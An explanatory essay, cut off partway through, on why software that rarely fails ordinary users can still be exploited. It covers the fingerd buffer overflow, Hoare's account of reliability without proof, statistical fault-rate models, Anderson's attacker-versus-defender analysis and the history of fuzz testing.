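# Why software that rarely fails its users can still be exploited by attackers

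## How software became dependable without proof

A program is reliable if it seldom fails in ordinary use, and secure if it withstands deliberate attempts to make it fail. Decades of testing and repair have produced a great deal of software that is reliable but not secure. An office computer may run for months without a crash and still need security fixes every month. Böhme (2024) observes in *Guarantees in Security* that attackers keep finding their way into even the most critical systems, despite decades of new ideas in defence.

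The gap between reliability and security matters to anyone who hopes to make a system safe by releasing it and fixing failures as they appear. Developers made most of the world's dependable software this way, but it is harder to say whether the method also works against an opponent who searches for the remaining weaknesses. People who worry about AI systems with aims their developers never intended have begun to ask the same question.

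### One small program

In the 1980s many Unix machines ran a small program called fingerd. Somebody on another machine sent it a line of text containing a user's name, and it sent back a few facts about that user. In his lecture slides, Bellovin (2007) shows two lines of code from the version in 4.3BSD, a Unix system from Berkeley. The first sets aside 512 bytes of memory for the incoming text. The second calls gets, a function in the C standard library, to read the text in. The function copies characters until the line ends, without checking whether they fit.

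That missing check is a *fault*, or bug: a mistake in a program's code or design, whether or not it ever causes trouble. A *failure* occurs when an input reaches a fault and the running program does something wrong. In fingerd, this happens when a line has 512 or more characters. Only 511 fit, because the function adds an end marker, and the excess overwrites whatever comes next in memory. Engineers generally distinguish faults from failures, as the textbook chapter *Reliability and Safety Problems* notes, but outsiders often don't. The blog post *many coding mistakes are not immediately detectable* (2020) disputes a claim by Tapper, an Oxford legal scholar, that most computer error either shows itself at once or comes from bad data typed in by people. The fault in fingerd fits neither description. Nobody has a user name 512 letters long, so the program could answer queries for years without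 any sign of a problem.

How often a fault causes failures depends on the inputs the program receives. The *operational profile* is the probability distribution of those inputs in ordinary use. For fingerd, they are mostly short names, with an occasional empty line or typo. *Reliability* is the probability that the program runs without failure for a given time under a given profile. If each request independently has probability *p* of reaching the fault, then *n* requests in a row pass without failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were one in a billion (an invented figure), a million requests in a row would pass without failure 99.9% of the time.

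An *adversary* is an agent that chooses inputs to cause failure, instead of drawing them from the operational profile. An adversary who knows about the 512-byte limit can send 600 characters, and for that request *p* is 1. The 99.9% figure is still correct, but only for ordinary users' requests.

A fault that someone can trigger to break a security property, such as secrecy, integrity or availability, is a *vulnerability*. An *exploit* is the input or program that turns the vulnerability into an effect the attacker wants. Bellovin's slides go through the standard one for this kind of fault. Near the 512 bytes, the computer keeps a return address, which tells the processor where to continue when the current function finishes. The attacker sends a line that begins with machine code and runs on long enough to overwrite that address with a new one, pointing back at the code. The function finishes,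 and the processor starts executing the attacker's instructions. In 1988 the self-spreading program now known as the Morris worm did this to fingerd on machines across the early internet. (A program that touches only the memory it is entitled to use is called memory-safe, and fingerd was not.)

A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not know about, so they have had zero days to fix it. Once somebody discloses a vulnerability, it normally receives an entry, called a *CVE*, in the public catalogue Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures.

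The draft textbook chapter *Schneider on Security* (2007) defines a trustworthy system as one that has all the functionality users expect and none they don't expect, despite attacks, component failures and operators' mistakes. Ordinary use is weak evidence of security because it mainly tests the first requirement. Each correct answer from fingerd helped confirm that it did its job, but even a million correct answers would not have revealed that it would also run any code a stranger sent it, which nobody had asked for.

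Security engineers have nicknames for the problems of reliability and security. Schneier (2001), in his *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, uses "Murphy's computer" for the problem of coping with random errors and mistakes, and "Satan's computer" for that of coping with an intelligent opponent who wants the program to fail in the worst way at the worst time. The second name comes from *Programming Satan's computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995), which discusses cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges by which machines prove their identity to each other. Such a protocol may consist of only two to five messages, yet researchers routinely found bugs in well-known protocols years after publication, because an opponent could alter the messages at will. The size of modern software therefore can't be the whole explanation of why it is insecure.

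### Hoare's question

In the 1970s, computer scientists worried about the size of programs. Tony Hoare was as qualified as anyone to speak for them. He invented the sorting method Quicksort, then devised Hoare logic, a system for reasoning rigorously about whether a program is correct, and he won the Turing Award in 1980, as PC Gamer's obituary recounts. Much of his career rested on the idea that large programs would need mathematical proof.

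*How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (Hoare, 1996) begins with the reasoning behind an earlier prediction about large programs. Professionally written programs reach the customer with between one and ten errors per thousand lines (this report calls them faults), and any one of them can in principle upset the whole system. At that rate, ten million lines of code would contain between ten thousand and a hundred thousand errors. It therefore seemed that nobody could build a usable system of that size, and that software controlling aircraft or nuclear power stations would kill people.

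Telephone exchanges ran continuously on tens of millions of lines of code, with thousands of updates a year. An analysis by Mackenzie reliably traced several thousand deaths to dependence on computers, but only about ten of them came from software errors, most from a couple of cases of miscalculated radiation doses in cancer treatment. Hardly any of this software had been formally proved correct.

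Hoare's explanation has five parts, and he stresses that most of them would look familiar in any other branch of engineering.

He starts with management. Companies had learned to review a project at each stage. Designers had to defend their decisions to experienced colleagues and rework whatever didn't convince them. The most valuable reviews come early, before anyone writes code.

Testing was more of a puzzle, since everyone in the field knew Dijkstra's remark that tests can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Hoare drew his answer from factory quality control, where a test of a finished product is also a test of the production line. When a product fails, a good manufacturer looks for the cause in the process as well as mending the item. Similarly, when a programming team's code passes severe tests the first time, this is evidence that its methods are sound, which also gives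 some assurance about the code no test reached. In *Retrospective* (2009), Hoare wrote that he had got testing "spectacularly wrong" because he hadn't seen that tests "test the programmer, not the program". He added that error-prone programmers, among whom he counted himself, soon leave the profession.

Programmers also over-engineered software, much as engineers build a bridge several times stronger than the worst expected load requires. Because memory was cheap, they could avoid clever tricks and allocate more space than they could ever need. They checked for exceptional cases that other code had already ruled out. They wrote audit programs that scan a system's tables and reset any suspicious record to a safe value. In one kind of system, these audits lengthened the average time between crashes from hours to months. If these measures failed, the system restarted itself so quickly that nobody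 noticed.

These measures work well against accidents but less well against attackers, and sometimes they help them. Hoare says that more than four fifths of a large system's code never runs, either in tests or in everyday service, and suggests that redundant checks may be part of the reason. That code is still on the machine, and in the 2009 essay he describes hackers "bringing dead code cunningly to life". A server that quietly restarts after a crash also gives an attacker whose first attempt failed another try. Hoare asks who cares whether a rare software fault or a passing hardware fault triggered a restart, which is a fair question when the causes are random.

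Theory also helped make software dependable, but indirectly. Structured programming (writing code without arbitrary jumps), strict checking of data types, and hiding a module's internal details from the rest of the program all came out of research on how to reason about programs. Millions of programmers adopted these practices without proving their programs correct. Hoare thought research should reach industry this way, after a delay of about twenty years.

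### Two kinds of mosquito

The remaining part is debugging, which Hoare found works even though it seemingly ought not to. Fixing errors as they are detected soon lowers the rate at which new ones appear. The same approach fails against mosquitoes, where swatting the ones that bite you is useless and one has to drain the swamp.

He resolves the paradox by supposing there are two populations of mosquitoes, vicious ones that bite at once and gentle ones that hardly ever bite. If you swat the vicious ones as they come, you can live comfortably among the gentle ones, although they are far more numerous.

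The way people use programs limits the harm that software errors do. Hoare writes that people use even the most general-purpose program only in "highly stereotyped ways", which exercise a tiny proportion of the possible paths through the code. The programmer's first tests catch the blunders that show up whenever a line runs. Regression tests, the old tests that a team reruns after each change, catch more errors and then stop finding any. The first customers run their existing work on the new version and hit nearly all of the remaining errors on the paths they use. After that, reports of new errors fall to a much lower and almost constant rate. Users also work around odd behavior, which is often easier than reporting it.

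Unused paths can still contain errors. According to figures Hoare had heard, regression tests execute less than thirty per cent of the code, and teams that work towards complete coverage keep finding errors up to the last line they test.

Hoare then estimates how many gentle errors a mature system contains. When engineers analyse a typical error at this stage, they often conclude that the circumstances behind it are so unlikely that they won't recur for five thousand years. Suppose users report a hundred new errors of this kind each year, and call the total number in the code *N*. Each error shows itself at a rate of 1/5,000 per year, so

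*N* × 1/5,000 = 100, and *N* = 500,000.

Half a million errors, in a system whose users are content. Now suppose the supplier corrects every error that anyone reports, and never introduces a new one in doing so. Removing a fifth of the total means correcting 100,000 errors, which takes a thousand years at a hundred a year. (Slightly longer, in fact. The reports thin out as the errors do, and with that allowance the answer is about 1,116 years.)

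Hoare's extrapolation is crude, as he says. It requires the five thousand years to refer to all the users who send in the hundred reports. If the figure applied to a single site, and a thousand sites were reporting, each error would show up somewhere every five years and the total would be only five hundred. His wording suggests he means all the users, but he doesn't say so. The extrapolation also assumes that all errors are equally rare. If their rates vary, as researchers measuring real systems have found, users mostly meet the more common errors, the rest are rarer still, and half a million is probably too low.

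From these numbers, Hoare concludes that past a certain stage, both customer and supplier save money by leaving such errors unreported and uncorrected. In a hypothetical example, if a failure would cost a million dollars and happens once in five thousand years, the expected loss is $200 a year. Paying a programmer to find the cause and change the code would cost more, and the change might break something else. Hoare's conclusion is right as long as failures occur by chance.

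### What changes when somebody looks

The figure of 5,000 years between failures depends on both the fault and the operational profile, because it measures how often ordinary use triggers the fault. If the inputs change, the figure can change even though the code stays the same. The long line that broke fingerd might have arrived by accident once in a century or once in ten thousand years, but someone who had read the source code could send it the same afternoon, and then send it to every other machine running the program. A million-dollar loss expected once in 5,000 years averages $200 a year, but an attacker can cause the full loss at any time.

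Hoare's own figures also show that ordinary repair would give defenders little help. If an attacker finds one of the half million errors and keeps it secret, the chance that normal use reveals the same error within the next year is about 1 in 5,000. Many of the errors would be useless to an attacker, since a misaligned column in a printout, for example, breaks no security property. But an attacker needs only one vulnerability. If one error in a thousand is a vulnerability, there would be five hundred to begin with, and about 499 would remain after ten years of correction at Hoare's pace.

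So leaving rare errors alone makes sense only if nobody goes looking for them. But Hoare's calculation covers only repairs prompted by users' reports, and maintainers can also search for faults themselves. The benefit of searching depends on how quickly attackers and maintainers each find faults and how many of the same faults they find, and the calculation includes neither.

An operational profile can also shift without an attacker. The best-known case comes from telephony, the industry Hoare admired most. In January 1990, a processor failed on one of AT&T's telephone switches (Bellovin, 2010). The switch took itself out of service, recovered, and sent its neighbours a message that it was back. That message exposed a bug in the neighbours' processors, which would now crash if two call attempts reached them within a hundredth of a second. Each switch had a backup processor with the same bug.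 As the crashed processors restarted, they sent recovery messages of their own, which set off more crashes. The root cause was one misplaced statement in the code. The bug rarely caused trouble in normal running because it needed a recovery message and two calls in quick succession, but once the first switch had failed, the network itself kept producing those conditions. The quick restart, one of Hoare's examples of sound over-engineering, spread the failure.

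The 1996 paper doesn't mention attackers, but Hoare's later writing gradually does. In January 2003, Hoare's *The Verifying Compiler* proposed that researchers build a tool to check programs for correctness before they run. One reason he gave was that viruses get in through errors like buffer overflow, the kind of fault fingerd had. A few pages later, he listed among the project's risks that many of the errors it detects "may be so rare that they are not worth correcting". The two remarks are hard to reconcile, because a buffer overflow may be just such a rare error until someone writes a virus to exploit it.

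By 2009 Hoare had changed his emphasis. In the *Retrospective*, he writes that people had assumed for years that a fatal accident and an expensive lawsuit would persuade managers to take verification seriously, but this never happened. When a software bug destroyed the Ariane 5 rocket on its first flight in 1996, managers responded with more testing, which was reasonable, since a test that ran the faulty code would have caught the bug. Hackers finally got the industry interested, because each worldwide shutdown they caused cost an estimated $4 billion. Hoare says they exploit vulnerabilities that "no reasonable test strategy could ever remove", and that only automatic analysis of the program text can find them. He had long called his invention of the null reference, a pointer that points at nothing, his billion-dollar mistake. In InfoQ's summary of a conference talk he gave, gets, the function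 in fingerd, counts as a multi-billion-dollar mistake because it gave malware an opening.

He also calls the hacker's arrival "totally unpredicted and unpredictable", which is hard to accept. The attack on fingerd came eight years before his 1996 paper, and Anderson and Needham wrote about hostile opponents a year before it. Security specialists already knew about attackers, but the people who studied program correctness were mostly thinking about accidents.

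The reliability half of his account has held up better. *Software quality* (2018), a blog post that asks his question again two decades later, finds that systems have grown far larger and that the question still sounds contemporary. Much of the software from his time is also still in use. The kernels of today's operating systems, Linux, Windows and Mach, were all in use in 1996, as *25 Years in Application Security* points out. Developers have rewritten and extended them many times since, so nobody can say how many errors from that period survive, but gentle errors by definition give nobody a reason to change the code around them.

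### How far to trust the witness

Both the 1996 paper and the 2009 essay are expert testimony, and Hoare collected no data set. He thanks programmers and managers at IBM, Digital and elsewhere for their judgement, and apologises for the lack of formal references. He introduces several numbers, such as the share of code that regression tests execute, with "has been reported" and cites no source for them.

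Such testimony is good evidence of what practitioners at several companies kept seeing. Error reports fall steeply after release and then level off, and the late errors look extremely unlikely once someone works out their cause. Hoare's report that industry managed without proof is more credible because he had spent decades arguing that large programs would need it.

Hoare's testimony carries less weight for errors that cause no noticeable trouble. Error reports don't cover them, and customers and managers can't see them, so the half-million figure and the claim that errors come in two kinds are both inferences. Hoare himself calls the dichotomy "conjectured", and near the end of the paper he suggests checking it against the development logs of real systems.

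## Mathematical models of rare faults and of those who look for them

Hoare guessed that a mature program has a few faults that often cause failures and a great many that hardly ever do. A simple model makes his guess precise enough to check against data. The model can also describe an attacker, which Hoare's account did not.

### One probability for each fault

Number the faults in a program, and let *q*ᵢ be the probability that a single ordinary use triggers fault *i*. The value depends on the operational profile as well as the code, so the same fault may have a different *q*ᵢ for a different group of users. As long as two faults seldom strike in the same use, the chance that a use goes wrong is about

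*q*₁ + *q*₂ + *q*₃ + …

If testers run the program *n* times on typical inputs and correctly repair every fault that appears, fault *i* survives only if all *n* runs miss it, which has probability (1 − *q*ᵢ)ⁿ. For small *q*ᵢ this is close to exp(−*nq*ᵢ), where exp(*x*) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*. The cut-off between faults that are found and faults that survive is fairly sharp. After a million runs, a fault that occurs once in 100,000 uses has about one chance in 22,000 of remaining, while a fault that occurs once in ten million uses has a 90% chance.

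The table follows an invented program through a million test runs.

| Chance of striking, per use | Faults before testing | Faults after testing | Failures they cause before | Failures they cause after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0 | 1 in 100 uses | none |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | almost certainly 0 | 1 in 1,000 uses | almost none |
| 1 in a billion | 10,000 | about 9,990 | 1 in 100,000 uses | 1 in 100,000 uses |

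Before testing, the software failed about once in 91 uses. After testing, it failed about once in 100,000, a more than thousandfold improvement, although the testers had found only about 120 of the 10,110 faults.

Suppose that one in a hundred of the rarest faults is a vulnerability, for a total of a hundred. A million test runs will probably remove none of them. An adversary who knows an input that reaches one succeeds on the first attempt, however small its *q*ᵢ. Testing prevents this only if it removed that particular fault, which has a probability of one in a thousand. The adversary must first find the fault, but the model does not yet include the effort this takes.

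### Adams's mainframes

Hoare suggested checking his conjecture against the logs of real systems. Edward Adams had already done something close to that in *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984), which reviewed the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) cites his data, in which about a third of the faults in some large systems each caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of execution. Adams concluded that most of the benefit of preventive repair came from removing a relatively small number of frequent faults, which turned up early in the life of the code.

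Adams's tables support Hoare's picture of many gentle faults, but not his two separate populations, because the vicious faults shade gradually into the gentle ones. *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* (Brady, Anderson and Ball, 1999) re-examines the tables and describes fault rates spread over several orders of magnitude, in nearly the same pattern from product to product.

Hoare and Adams both give 5,000 years, a suspiciously exact match. Hoare gave no source for the figure and may well have taken it from Adams, in which case it isn't independent evidence. "Years of execution" also suggests the running time of a single machine, and on that reading there would be far fewer faults than Hoare's half a million. However, Adams could only tabulate faults that somebody had noticed, so the very rarest are missing from his data and the true total can't be determined from it.

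### Why testing pays off more and more slowly

As testing continues, the failure rate of a whole program in practice falls much more slowly than the chance that one particular fault survives, which falls exponentially. In Adams's data, as Brady and colleagues describe it, the likelihood that test number *t* fails is about *k*/*t*, where *k* is a constant for the system, so halving the failure rate requires doubling the total amount of testing. Bishop and Bloomfield had published a similar result in 1996. Brady and colleagues explain the pattern using mathematics from thermodynamics, but the core of their explanation needs very little of it.

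Start with an upper limit. Let *E*(*t*) be the failure rate after *t* tests. Every failure exposes a fault and the testers repair it, so *E* never rises. The rate was therefore at least *E*(*t*) throughout the testing, and the testers should by now have found at least *t* × *E*(*t*) faults. Turned round, this gives

*E*(*t*) ≤ (faults found so far) / *t*.

To see where *k*/*t* comes from, suppose the rates are spread so widely that every factor of ten contains equally many faults. There are as many between one in a thousand and one in ten thousand as there are between one in a million and one in ten million. In symbols, the number of faults with rates between *q* and *q* + d*q* is (*k*/*q*) d*q*. Each of them adds *q* to the failure rate if it is still there, which has probability exp(−*qt*). Adding them all up,

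*E*(*t*) = ∫ *q* × (*k*/*q*) × exp(−*qt*) d*q* = *k* ∫ exp(−*qt*) d*q* ≈ *k*/*t*.

After *t* tests, faults much more common than one in *t* are gone, and much rarer ones cause few failures. Nearly all the remaining failures come from faults with rates around 1/*t*. Running ten times as many tests removes most of these faults, but nearly all the failures that remain then come from faults with rates around 1/(10*t*).

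Each tenfold increase in testing removes about 2.3*k* faults. If *k* is 10, a program fails once in 100,000 uses after a million tests. Nine million more tests would expose about 23 more faults and lower the failure rate to one in a million. The test results would look much the same whether fifty or fifty thousand extremely rare faults then remained.

The upper limit holds if repairs are perfect and the pattern of inputs stays fixed. The *k*/*t* law also depends on the even spread, for which the evidence is mixed. Adams's tables show that spread among the rarer faults. Among the more common ones, the density is roughly proportional to *q* to the power −1.5, and the same integral then gives a failure rate that falls only as one over the square root of *t*. A table in Littlewood and Strigini, from the testing of a command-and-control system, looks more like the slower law. Between the 40th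 and 130th failures, total test time grew nearly twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364 units, while the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054. So *k*/*t* may be too optimistic for the earlier part of debugging.

Brady and colleagues also derive what they call a version of Murphy's law: testing removes the smallest number of faults consistent with the tests applied. The other faults remain until somebody uses the system differently. They had seen this in their own work. A debugging team would reach the point of diminishing returns and hand the program to another tester, and important bugs would soon turn up.

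Code that seldom runs is a special case of this. A component that runs in only one test out of a thousand has had a thousandth of the testing, so each time it runs it is about a thousand times as likely to fail as a component of the same initial quality that runs in every test. Ordinary users also run it only a thousandth as often, so it causes them no more trouble than the other component. But an attacker who can make the program run it on every attempt gets the thousandfold failure rate.

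### How much a clean test can support

Suppose the testing goes perfectly and the program runs for *t*₀ hours without any failure. Littlewood and Strigini asked how long one could then expect it to go on. They start from an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate and update that observer's beliefs by Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The probability of a further *t* hours without failure comes out as

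*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

When *t* equals *t*₀, this probability is one half. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 such hours is 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10%.

This is adequate for an office program but far from adequate for an airliner, which is usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of a thousand aircraft would have about one chance in ten of such a failure over thirty years, so the requirement isn't excessive. But an observer would have to see a billion hours without failure before giving even odds that the next billion would also be free of failure. Strong prior beliefs can shorten the wait, but then the conclusion depends mostly on those beliefs. In one of their examples, an observer who wants to conclude from a thousand hours of testing that the median time to failure is a million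 hours essentially has to believe it beforehand.

Butler and Finelli, at NASA's Langley Research Center, reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). A system with one chance in a billion of failing on a ten-hour flight fails on average once in ten billion hours, which is more than 1.1 million years of testing with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running side by side. They also checked whether repairing the program during testing would help. In an earlier experiment, five repairs had cut one program's chance of failure per input from 0.98 to less than 0.001. If that trend continued, and the program handled ten inputs a second, it would meet the airliner standard after 23 repairs, but the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

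All these figures refer to the inputs used in the test. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to use measurements from one environment to predict reliability in another. Prediction would be harder still for an attack, because an attacker looks for inputs that the test left out. A billion hours of ordinary use without a failure would satisfy the airliner requirement but give the owner almost no information about how the software would withstand an attack.

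### A lone attacker and a well-funded defender

Ross Anderson, who helped derive the *k*/*t* result, quantifies the attacker's search in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). He imagines a large product, such as Windows 2000, with a million bugs, each of which turns up on average once in a billion hours of testing. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to steal a list of informers from a British Army computer. He has a day job, so he can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian's job is to find the bugs before Paddy does. He has the source code, dozens of PhDs and an information-sharing deal with allied governments, and he gets 10 million hours of testing a year.

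If each of a million bugs appears once per billion hours, one of them appears every thousand hours on average, so Paddy finds a bug in his first year. Anderson's figures for Brian by then, 100,000 bugs found and a 10% chance of having found Paddy's, are both ten times too high. At one bug per thousand hours, Brian finds 10,000 bugs in ten million hours. That is 1% of the total, so the chance that he has found Paddy's bug is also 1%. The correction strengthens Anderson's point, because at that pace Brian would need about 69 years for an even chance of finding Paddy's bug.

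If software has *N* bugs and each takes *M* hours to find, an attacker needs about *M*/*N* hours to find any one of them. A defender needs about *M* hours to find a particular one, or *N* times as many. Brian, the defender, has 10,000 times as many hours as Paddy, the attacker, but *N* is a million, so Brian would still take about 100 times as long to find a particular bug as Paddy would to find any bug.

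Anderson considers several ways Brian might overcome Paddy's advantage. If only 1% of the bugs matter for security, Paddy has to recruit a hundred helpers, but this still takes far less effort than Brian's testing. A new compiler might remove a whole class of bugs at once, such as the stack overflows that Anderson supposes make up half of the critical ones. By the formula, however, halving the number of bugs only doubles Paddy's search time, so such a measure has to remove nearly all of them to change the outcome. Designers could also make the security-critical part of the system small enough for testers to find every bug in it. Anderson thought this unlikely to happen soon, because it would make applications harder to write and so drive developers away from the platform.

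The example is limited because it assumes that all the bugs are equally rare, which is not what Adams found. Under that assumption, Brian's year of work barely affects Paddy, who needs 1,010 hours to find his first bug instead of 1,000. If the bugs' failure rates vary widely, however, Brian removes the bugs that Paddy would have found first. After 10 million hours of Brian's testing, the *k*/*t* law gives a failure rate of *k* per 10 million hours. If *k* is 100, Paddy needs about 100,000 hours to find a bug, which is a century of his spare time, even if Brian does no more testing. If *k* is 10,000, Paddy again finds one bug a year. The defender's handicap is then *k* instead of the total number of bugs.

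So the outcome depends on how many vulnerabilities slightly more testing would find, and the model can't supply that number. Records of disclosed vulnerabilities provide some evidence, but the number is still hard to determine. Anderson himself calls the million equal bugs "an extreme case" in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002).

### Does secrecy help?

Advocates of open source say that publishing a program's code helps defenders find bugs, and opponents say that it helps attackers. In his 2002 paper, Anderson mainly argues that under ideal assumptions publishing the code helps both equally and so makes no difference overall.

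Suppose that hiding the source code makes every fault *λ* times harder to find, for testers and attackers alike. The hours the testers have put in then count for only *t*/*λ*, so more faults remain. But an attacker also meets each remaining fault only 1/*λ* as often. The attacker's rate of success is therefore

(1/*λ*) × *k*/(*t*/*λ*) = *k*/*t*,

the same as with the code in the open.

The cancellation depends on the *k*/*t* law. If the faults were all equally rare, as in the story of Paddy and Brian, Brian's testing would achieve little with or without the source, and hiding the source would make Paddy's search *λ* times longer. Anderson's two best-known arguments therefore rest on different assumptions about how rare faults are.

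Anderson never claimed that real systems meet the conditions. A later version of the paper, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, compares the result with a theorem in economics that all well-behaved auctions raise the same revenue. Yet governments that sold radio spectrum under slightly different rules raised very different sums. Anderson thinks such a theorem is useful because it directs attention to the conditions that fail in practice.

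Timing can give attackers or defenders an advantage. If a vendor's staff test with the source code and outsiders then attack without it, the outsiders are at a disadvantage by a factor of *λ*, at least until outside testers put in so many more hours that they outweigh the early work. When a researcher publishes a new kind of attack, anyone can check whether it applies to Linux by reading the code, but trying it on Windows takes much more work. Repairs can also lag far behind discovery. According to Adams, IBM fixed a mainframe bug the eighth time somebody reported it. Anderson's team once gave a vendor nine months' notice before publishing a flaw, and the company spent all of it arguing about which department was to blame.

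Attention is also uneven, because volunteers mostly fix the failures that annoy them. Anderson doubts that they would study Linux's smartcard drivers as hard as a hostile government might. In the later paper he compares Windows and Linux, which each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year. Windows had perhaps ten to twenty times as many users and, according to the model, should have been that much more reliable, but it clearly wasn't. He infers that Linux compensated for having fewer users with better initial code or more effective testing. This is plausible, but with two free quantities to adjust, the model could have fitted almost any result.

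### Testing the assumptions

The models assume that faults are independent, that attackers search at random and that repairs add no new faults. None of these assumptions is quite true, and some departures from them help attackers while others help defenders.

Finding one fault often helps people find others like it. The cryptographic processors that protect cash-machine PINs had been in use for some twenty years with little outside attention. Anderson recounts that after researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, many more soon followed and the technology became largely ineffective. Similarity can also help defenders, because compilers and analysis tools can block many stack overflows, the kind of fault in fingerd, together.

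Separately written programs don't fail independently either. Some engineers have several teams write the same program separately and let the versions vote, hoping that the teams won't make the same mistakes. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991), an earlier version of Butler and Finelli's paper, gives an example of three versions that each fail once in a million runs. With one run a second and independent failures, the chance that the vote goes wrong in a given hour is about one in a hundred million. Without independence, it could be as high as one in a hundred. In experiments, voting has improved reliability, but by much less than independence would imply. Littlewood and Strigini attribute part of the shortfall to inputs that are hard for everyone to handle correctly, which are also the inputs an attacker would try.

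The least realistic assumption is that attackers search at random. They read code, concentrate on recent additions and look for mistakes they have seen elsewhere. The model can account for this by giving each fault a second probability, *a*ᵢ, that an hour of the attacker's search finds it. Ordinary use removes faults with a large *q*ᵢ, which hinders the attacker only to the extent that those faults also have a large *a*ᵢ. The fault in fingerd had a tiny *q*ᵢ, but anyone who read those two lines of code with an attack in mind could see it.

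Defenders can search the way attackers do and so remove the faults with a large *a*ᵢ. The *k*/*t* argument then applies to hours of hostile searching instead of hours of use. Fuzzing experiments have measured how fast the effort needed to find further bugs rises in this kind of search. If both sides use the same methods, they also tend to find the same faults, which gives Brian much better odds than 1%. But it is difficult to search as well as the attackers do. Anderson remarks that the vendor's own testers are often much worse at it than the competitors and ambitious research students who attack a product once it is on sale.

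Brady and colleagues mention a proposal to count each repair as removing only 0.85 of a fault on average. This changes the constants, but the *k*/*t* law still holds. They add that automated tests quickly catch new faults in the parts of the program that the old tests cover. Littlewood and Strigini are more worried, because a single bad repair can do unlimited damage. They also cite Adams's evidence that some large systems eventually reach a stage where a repair is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

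New features raise the same problem on a larger scale. If programmers add new faults at a rate of *a* per test and remove one fault after each failure, the number of faults stops falling once the failure rate drops to *a*. Anderson expects real products to stay near this balance, with the new code in each release adding about as many faults as repairs have removed since the last one.

Even that balance describes only the failures users see. A repair might replace a fault that causes a failure once in a thousand uses with one that does so once in a trillion. Users would then see far fewer failures, but an attacker would still have just as many faults to look for.

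## Fuzzing experiments on mature software

*Fuzzing* is the easiest way for a defender to search as attackers do. A fuzzer automatically runs a program on very many generated inputs and watches for crashes or other violations. The inputs have little to do with the operational profile, so fuzzing roughly measures the faults that ordinary use doesn't reveal. Programmers used the technique long before it had a name. According to *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026), it goes back to the 1950s, when programs still came on punch cards.

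### Noise on the line

On a stormy night in 1988, Barton Miller of the University of Wisconsin logged in to his office computer from home over a phone line. The rain caused noise on the line, which added stray characters to what he typed. He was surprised that these characters crashed standard Unix programs.

*An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (Miller, Fredriksen and So, 1989) describes tests of 88 utilities on six versions of Unix, although no version had all 88. The researchers wrote a program called fuzz that produces random characters, and a second program that passes them to software expecting a person at a terminal, such as a text editor. They fed the utilities streams of 1,000 to 100,000 random characters and counted a crash or a hang as a failure. They didn't check whether the output was correct, so they would have missed any fault that only produced a wrong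 answer.

The table sets their results beside those of a repeat that Miller's group carried out in 2020.

| Study | System | Utilities tested | Crashed or hung |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | VAX (4.3BSD) | 85 | 25 (29%) |
| First | Sun | 83 | 21 (25%) |
| First | HP | 75 | 25 (33%) |
| First | Xenix | 55 | 16 (29%) |
| First | IBM AIX | 49 | 12 (24%) |
| First | Sequent | 73 | 19 (26%) |
| 2020 | Linux | 74 | 9 (12%) |
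| 2020 | macOS | 76 | 12 (16%) |
| 2020 | FreeBSD | 78 | 15 (19%) |

The programs that failed in the first study included vi and emacs, the two most popular screen editors at the time. AIX, which IBM had put through commercial product testing, did hardly better than the other systems.

Running past the end of an array was one of the most common mistakes. Random characters crashed the file-transfer program ftp and the remote-login program telnet through gets, the same function the Morris worm exploited in fingerd. Random input, generated without knowledge of the code, had therefore exposed a kind of fault that an attacker was exploiting at about the same time.

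A person can use a crash found by random testing to write an input that random typing would practically never produce. The string !o%8f crashed a version of the C shell, which put the user's text into an error message and passed the message to a printing function that treats a percent sign as an instruction. Once the researchers understood this, they wrote !o%888888888f by hand, and most versions of the shell tried to print almost 889 million spaces.

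Five years after the first report, Miller, Koski and colleagues found in *Fuzz Revisited* that every system they could compare had improved. The free GNU and Linux utilities failed noticeably less often than the commercial ones, with a failure rate of 9% on Linux. By comparison, the 2020 results look like a relapse. Miller, Zhang and Heymann (2021) conclude in *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing* that one can at least say "things have not gotten better".

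However, the new test was also harder. Its largest inputs were about 100 million characters long, a thousand times the old limit, and nine utilities failed only on inputs above that limit. Three of those nine were among the Linux failures. Without them, the Linux failure rate is 6 out of 74, or 8%, compared with 9% in 1995. The list of utilities had also changed, so the safest conclusion is that the failure rate changed little in a quarter of a century.

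Five utilities that had failed in earlier studies failed again, but none of them for the same reason. For many of the new failures, the researchers found the year when the mistake entered the code. The mistakes in ctags, checknr and the zsh shell apparently dated from 1994, so in 25 years of use either nobody had run into them or nobody had been annoyed enough to get them fixed. In ctags, the loop that lacks a length check is a few lines above one that has it. Some of the inputs that caused failures were simple. The parser generator bison hung on a file containing only a carriage return, because of a mistake that lasted from 2012 to 2019.

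### Keeping the inputs that reach new code

Purely random input rarely gets far into a program that expects a particular format. When Miller's group tested graphical programs in 1995, random bytes mostly exercised the code that checks incoming messages. Messages with valid fields reached deeper code and exposed more bugs.

Coverage-guided fuzzing builds up the necessary structure by trial and error. SQLite's developers, in *How SQLite Is Tested*, credit the first practical tool of this kind to Michal Zalewski, who released American Fuzzy Lop, or AFL, in 2014. Its successor AFL++ works in much the same way:

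1. A person supplies a few sample inputs, called seeds.
2. A special compiler adds instructions to the program that record which branches it takes. AFL notes each pair of consecutive locations in the code, as the slides *Evaluating Fuzz Testing and other technologies* explain.
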